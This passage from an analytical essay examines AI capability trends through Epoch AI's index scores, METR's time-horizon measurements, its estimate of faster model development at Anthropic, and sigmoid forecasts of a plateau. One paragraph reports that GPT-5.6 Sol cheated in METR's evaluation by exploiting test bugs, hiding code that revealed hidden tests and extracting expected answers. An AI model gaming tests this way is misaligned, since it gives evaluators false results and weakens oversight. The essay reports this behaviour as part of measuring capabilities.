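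| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | +0.5 |

Progress slowed briefly after the frontier passed 145 in April 2025. From o3 to GPT-5 Pro, the record rose only 3.2 points in about six months, less than half the usual pace, and in October 2025 this could reasonably have been read as a slowdown at the expert level. The record then rose 12.2 points in eight months, and the frontier was back above the trend line by March 2026. Even at the frontier's lowest point relative to the line, GPT-5 Pro was less than two months behind, and the gap was within the uncertainty of its score.

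The scores do not look like a lasting slowdown. If the pace had halved after o3, the record would have reached about 155 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, and the bottom of its 90% interval is 159.3.

The rates before and after the crossing depend on which model marks it. With o3 as the dividing point, the record rose by 17.6 points a year before and 13.4 after, a fall of about a quarter. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, released 16 days earlier, the rates are 14.6 and 15.0. Because the line was fitted to these same models, their distances from it must average zero. A gradual slowdown would instead put models below the line at both ends and above it in the middle. In the table, the stretch below the line is in the middle, so if the record bends at all, it bends upwards.

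The committee's level was even less of a barrier. Gemini 3 Pro reached about 153 in November 2025, and the record rose at nearly 17 points a year over the next seven months. No model has come close to 182, the level of top performers, so the index cannot yet show whether progress slows there.

### Late 2026 and METR's estimate for Anthropic

No model beat Claude Fable 5 in the rest of the summer, and by the start of September the frontier was almost three points below the line. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The line was at 165.3 in early September, so the frontier had caught up. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores as new results come in, and shortly before, it had put GPT-5.6 Sol about a point lower, at 161.1,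 so a difference of a point means little.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate was based mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

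Epoch AI's public index shows a similar pattern. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 at the end of February 2024 to 146.9 at the end of September 2025, or 12.9 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 by June 2026, or 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. Over the same two periods, the frontier as a whole sped up only from about 15 to 18 points a year.

Part of Anthropic's speed-up was therefore catching up, since it was three points behind the frontier in September 2025 and led by June. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had offered the same explanation for an earlier jump by Anthropic's Claude Mythos. METR gave two other possible explanations for the lower all-developer figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

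Anthropic's models passed about 145 on the index, the level of domain experts, between August and September 2025. The faster period began just afterward, which does not fit well with the idea of a barrier. METR tentatively estimates that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation. If METR is right, Ng's argument that human help runs out becomes less important, because AI is now helping too.

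Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

### Why average people can outrank experts

Placing the human groups is the weakest part of the exercise. When the Policy Lab used all 38 benchmarks, average people ranked above skilled generalists and domain experts in ability.

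This happens because the scale measures how hard a benchmark is for AI. Several of the 38 benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI and SimpleBench, consist of questions that are easy for people but were long hard for AI. Most of the scores for average people come from these tests, so the fitting procedure counts average people as solving very hard problems. Researchers have rarely given these tests to experts, whose scores come mostly from questions that are hard for everyone.

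The Policy Lab's main analysis leaves out the eight easy benchmarks. The Policy Lab also tried filling some of the gaps by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above average people, who still came out too high. The Policy Lab attributes this to missing data, because no one had measured average people on the hard tests.

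Removing the easy benchmarks makes sense for ranking people, but it takes out the tests on which people do best relative to AI. This probably makes the crossing dates earlier. It also limits the dates to technical and scientific questions, so a barrier in common sense or visual reasoning could exist without affecting them.

The remaining scores are few and inconsistent. Models are estimated to have passed skilled generalists in February 2024, but did not reach the generalists' OSWorld score of 72.4% until December 2025. The generalists' GPQA score of 21.9% is lower than guessing would give, and the formula does not correct for guessing. The committee's score on PRBench Finance is the rate at which experts agreed with each other, not a test result. The estimate for top performers depends on one Olympiad medallist and one top player of a geography game. Moving a group by half a unit would shift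 its crossing by about seven months, so the rates of progress before and after a crossing are more reliable than its date.

### Uneven skills behind a single number

A single ability score works fairly well for comparing AI models, explaining about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Ho and colleagues found a pattern in the errors. Anthropic's models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

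These differences can change which model holds the record. Lee split the index by subject and gave GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 61 on a rival index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1, so whether the frontier advanced that month depends on the choice of tests. The Epoch index also counts each benchmark equally, regardless of size, so splitting one into two similar halves would double its weight.

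Progress on some skills could also stall at the human level without showing up in an average. If half of the skills in an index stopped improving at that level and the other half improved twice as fast, the index's trend could stay roughly straight. Some skills have clearly improved faster than others since 2024, as the steady rate on WeirdML shows.

The faster progress is mostly in mathematics and programming tasks with checkable answers, and Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence also involves tasks with clear answers. The imitation argument applies to skills such as giving advice, and the index contains few tests of those. The index is therefore good evidence against a barrier at human level in checkable work, but weak evidence about other kinds of work.

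The index may also become less precise as models approach the maximum score on its hardest tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The 90% interval for the top-scoring model was 3.2 points wide in April 2025 (o3) and 6.4 points wide in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5). Some of that widening is expected, because the scale is fixed at 130 and 150 and uncertainty grows with distance from those points.

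A model can also match experts on this scale without being able to do their job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

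## Task length measured in human working time

A combined index can show that AI systems are improving, but METR's time horizon comes closer to showing how much work they can do unaided. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes 50% of the time. Tasks have no maximum length, so the curve cannot flatten because of a maximum score, as it can when results are percentages.

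Charts of time horizons have no line marking human performance because they measure a task's length by how long people take to do it. By construction, a person with the right skills finishes an eight-hour task in about eight hours, if she finishes it at all. A barrier at the human level would have to appear as a bend at some particular task length, and the arguments for a slowdown don't specify one. A working day and a working week are the obvious lengths to check.

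### How METR turns timed people into a horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and try to finish as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

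Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and a program checks the results. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the task length, σ is the sigmoid function, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Ho and colleagues used this formula to combine benchmarks, with ln *h* as latent ability and ln *t* as difficulty. They inferred difficulty from models' scores, while METR bases it on how long people needed to complete the tasks. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, latent ability on this scale rises linearly over time.

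*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, also reports the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, which is about one-fifth of the 50% horizon. On that pattern, a model with a one-hour 50% horizon would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 20% of five-hour tasks and 6% of 25-hour tasks.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system works alone for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the system has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

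The people METR times are also new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would be faster. METR therefore thinks its task lengths are probably longer than professionals would need for the same tasks in their own jobs.

### From seven months to under four

The 2025 paper put the doubling time at about seven months for the whole period since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. These are some of the horizons, in minutes:

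| Model | Released | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Range, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

METR (2026) reported that the revision left the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days but shortened the more recent figures, from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023 and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The models themselves had not changed, but older ones did worse on the new tasks and newer ones did better, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

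In November 2026 METR moved to a still longer task set, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

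The 3.6-month figure, about 110 days, is 21 days longer than January's 89 days. This is weak evidence of a slowdown because the two figures come from different task sets, and changing the tasks in January had already moved the figure by 20 days with no change in the models.

Progress also did not slow as horizons passed the length of a working day. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, both below eight hours, the horizon doubled 1.4 times in about seven months, or once every five months. If GPT-6 Astra's working week means 40 hours, the horizon then doubled 2.9 times in just over nine months, or once every three months or so. The apparent speed-up could be an artefact, because the second figure compares horizons measured on two different task sets. But progress could have stalled at eight hours only if the new set overstates horizons about fivefold.

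### When the long tasks ran out

Time horizons have no maximum, but any set of tasks used to measure them has a longest task. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 it had few left.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task set contained 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

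A simplified example shows why the range was so wide. Suppose a model solves 12 of 20 tasks that each take a person eight hours, a success rate of 60%. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. If success falls with task length as it did in the 2025 paper, 40% implies a horizon of 5 hours, 60% implies 13 hours, and 80% implies 40 hours. Different results on a handful of tasks can therefore change the estimated horizon severalfold, as with the last hard questions on any ageing benchmark.

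In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At that point it had no figures for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or breaks the rules of the task. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed part of the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

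The record between February and November 2026 is therefore too poor to show whether growth sped up or slowed. Opus 4.6's 12 hours and Astra's 40 give a doubling time of about four months over that period. If Opus 4.6's horizon were 5.3 hours, the doubling time would be under two and a half months, and if it were 66 hours, the horizon would have shrunk over the period.

Cotra's own forecasts show how hard the pace was to judge. In January she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March she thought that estimate was far too low and guessed over 100 hours. The November figure of about a working week is between the two estimates.

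She also wonders whether the idea of a time horizon still makes sense for very long tasks. Several people can share a month-long software project, though they can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, and a year-long project nearly always splits into smaller pieces. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could do them separately. If most year-long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size.

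Cotra thinks splitting big projects into smaller tasks probably won't fully work, because splitting a project cleanly is itself a long task. If she is wrong, time horizons could rise sharply once they reach some length, with no matching jump in ability. Doubling the horizon from one hour to two may also reflect a different gain in ability than doubling it from one month to two, so a mild bend in this curve would need the same caution as a mild bend in log-odds.

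### How much depends on the human times

Most of the longest tasks have no measured human completion time. In the January set, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. Faisal reports that the human times in the November set are also mostly estimates.

METR treats each task's length as exactly known. ErnestScribbler's LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) tested how much this matters by letting task lengths vary to allow for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people tried, and tasks that nobody finished. The time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

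The horizons themselves changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 40-hour horizon into 17 or 92 hours.

An error that applies equally to all tasks doesn't change the doubling time, because it multiplies every model's horizon by the same number. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up or down and its slope stays the same. An error that grows with task length does change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible error of this kind, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and the published data cannot rule it out.

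If the people who tried the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who tried the one-minute tasks, the true doubling time would be about 10% shorter than METR's, because with people of equal skill the range between those tasks would span 9.9 doublings instead of 8.9. Errors in estimated times could have the opposite effect. If METR's estimates for week-long tasks are twice as long as they should be, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 20 hours, and the horizon has doubled 4.3 times since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not 5.3. The doubling time over that period would then be almost a quarter longer, a noticeable change but far from a plateau.

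### A sigmoid fitted to the same data

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that time horizons might be about to level off. They took the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and fitted this curve:

$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

Here *d* is the release date and γ is the level at which the curve flattens. The best fit had its turning point, where growth in hours starts to slow, on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential. METR had also tried a sigmoid and found a turning point far in the future.

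Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each side measures errors. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fit their sigmoid by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, which, judging by their size, are in minutes. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes) is then 17 minutes, or about 300 when squared, while a 10% miss on GPT-4 is half a minute, or 0.3 when squared. The newest model therefore counts about a thousand times as much as GPT-4, so the sigmoid has to follow the last few points closely but can be badly wrong about everything before 2024 with little effect on the total error.

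The exponential's large error is also misleading as a sign of a coming plateau, because it came mainly from progress speeding up. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025 and doubling every 196 days, the exponential predicts 67 minutes for o3, 90 for xAI's Grok 4, 100 for GPT-5 and 144 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measured 94, 109, 138 and 173. These four underestimates account for about two-thirds of the exponential's error of 340.

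Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the curves minimise different errors, and that they tested each curve on the data they fitted it to. Their sigmoid has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two, so with 15 models some improvement in fit was certain. They present the result as a plausible alternative that shows how fragile exponential forecasts are. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, makes the same argument and also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

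Results from later models provide the missing test on new data. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the turning point. This curve's turning point is in June 2025, when the record was around 100 minutes, between o3's 94 in April and Grok 4's 109 in July, so it would level off at about 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out within days of the last model in the paper's data, and METR estimated its time horizon at 289 minutes on the original tasks. The interval around that estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the result did not refute the paper's curve on its own. The result for Opus 4.6 did, because the bottom of its interval was 5.3 hours, above the predicted plateau. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is about twelve times that plateau.

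Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which has held up better than the first. It treats a system's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the base language model and one from reasoning training, each following its own S-curve. Both abilities raise the logarithm of the horizon until the first levels off, after which only the second does. Once both have leveled off, growth stops unless somebody finds a third source of improvement. Ge and colleagues also prove a general version, in which progress from any number of evenly spaced S-curves looks roughly exponential for a long time and then levels off.

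Ge and colleagues put the turning point of the basic model at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. Until about July 2026, the product model and METR's seven-month exponential made similar predictions. By the rough extrapolation above, both predicted a horizon of about five and a half hours in early July. METR had already measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February, so the measured horizon exceeded both predictions before they diverged. Ge and colleagues could reasonably reply that a further breakthrough had arrived, since their plateau assumes there is none. But then no rise in the horizon could prove the model wrong, and the date of any plateau would remain open.

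Scott Alexander's May 2026 reply, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, reproduced a chart in which the next model released after the analysis departed from the simple sigmoid. He listed this first among cases where forecasters predicted too early that a trend would level off, ahead of United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilise.

Alexander's example of a trend that did end supports the idea of stacked S-curves. Aircraft speed records climbed through propellers, turbojets and ramjets, each of which improved until it reached its own limit. They stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody wanted to pay for the next technology. A smart engineer could have worked out the limit of ramjets from physics. He complains that people who predict a plateau in AI rarely offer anything comparable, such as a calculation of how far computing power or reasoning training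 can go. Ge and colleagues do offer a mechanism, but they estimate when it will run out from the same few data points.

Even if the first curve had been right, a plateau at 200 minutes would have been unrelated to human ability, because people routinely finish much longer tasks.

### Work that nobody can check quickly

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. The 2025 paper found that models did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks, and METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

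The November 2026 update adds some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had reported in September that one of the five hard tasks it gave Claude Opus 5.5 before release was a test of conceptual arguments.

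Models are still improving at evaluation design. METR rated them "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and it rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Since METR's staff found none of the designs useful, the bar must be lower than the standard of work they would use.

These tasks can't yet show whether progress slows at the human level, because models are still below it. They may eventually be able to, since Silver and Sutton's warning about human raters applies here. If models designed evaluations that were better than METR's researchers could recognise, the scores would stop rising even if the models kept improving. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish, and Faisal notes that there are few judgement tasks so far.

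Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, commenting on the update for *MIT Technology Review*, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. OpenAI reported the same week that its models do worse on the work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks.

Ramez Naam (2026), an author and investor, tried to measure this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google.

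Naam attributes the gap to selection bias in benchmarks. Benchmark makers need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, which excludes the messy parts of real work. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

His largest ratios overstate the gap. He estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure, but he extrapolated that horizon through the Epoch index rather than taking it from a METR measurement. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and 80% horizons are still about five times shorter, METR's own data imply an 80% horizon of roughly eight hours, or about 40 times OpenAI's figure. He also compares the strongest model from any company with whichever models OpenAI's staff were using.

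A forty-fold gap is still large, but faulty tasks could explain a good part of it, and Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he answers. Suppose no system could complete 15% of employees' requests, perhaps because the instructions are too vague or an essential file is missing. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a system then has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. If success falls with task length as it does in METR's data, that makes the 80% horizon one-fifth as long. If 20% of requests were impossible, no system could have an 80% horizon.

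The gap would grow if the share of impossible requests rose, but not if it stayed fixed, because a fixed share shortens every model's horizon by the same factor. An increase from 15% to 18% would cut the horizon almost threefold again, about as much as Faisal says the gap has widened since June. Employees may well give better models vaguer and harder work, though that is a guess. An 80% threshold on real requests is so sensitive to such changes that a slowly rising internal horizon is weak evidence that ability is growing more slowly.

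It is also unclear whether 16 minutes is far below the human level on this work. METR's scale assumes that people eventually finish the tasks. A new employee who received the same short request and could not ask questions might also fail more than one time in five, which would put her own 80% horizon on those requests close to zero.
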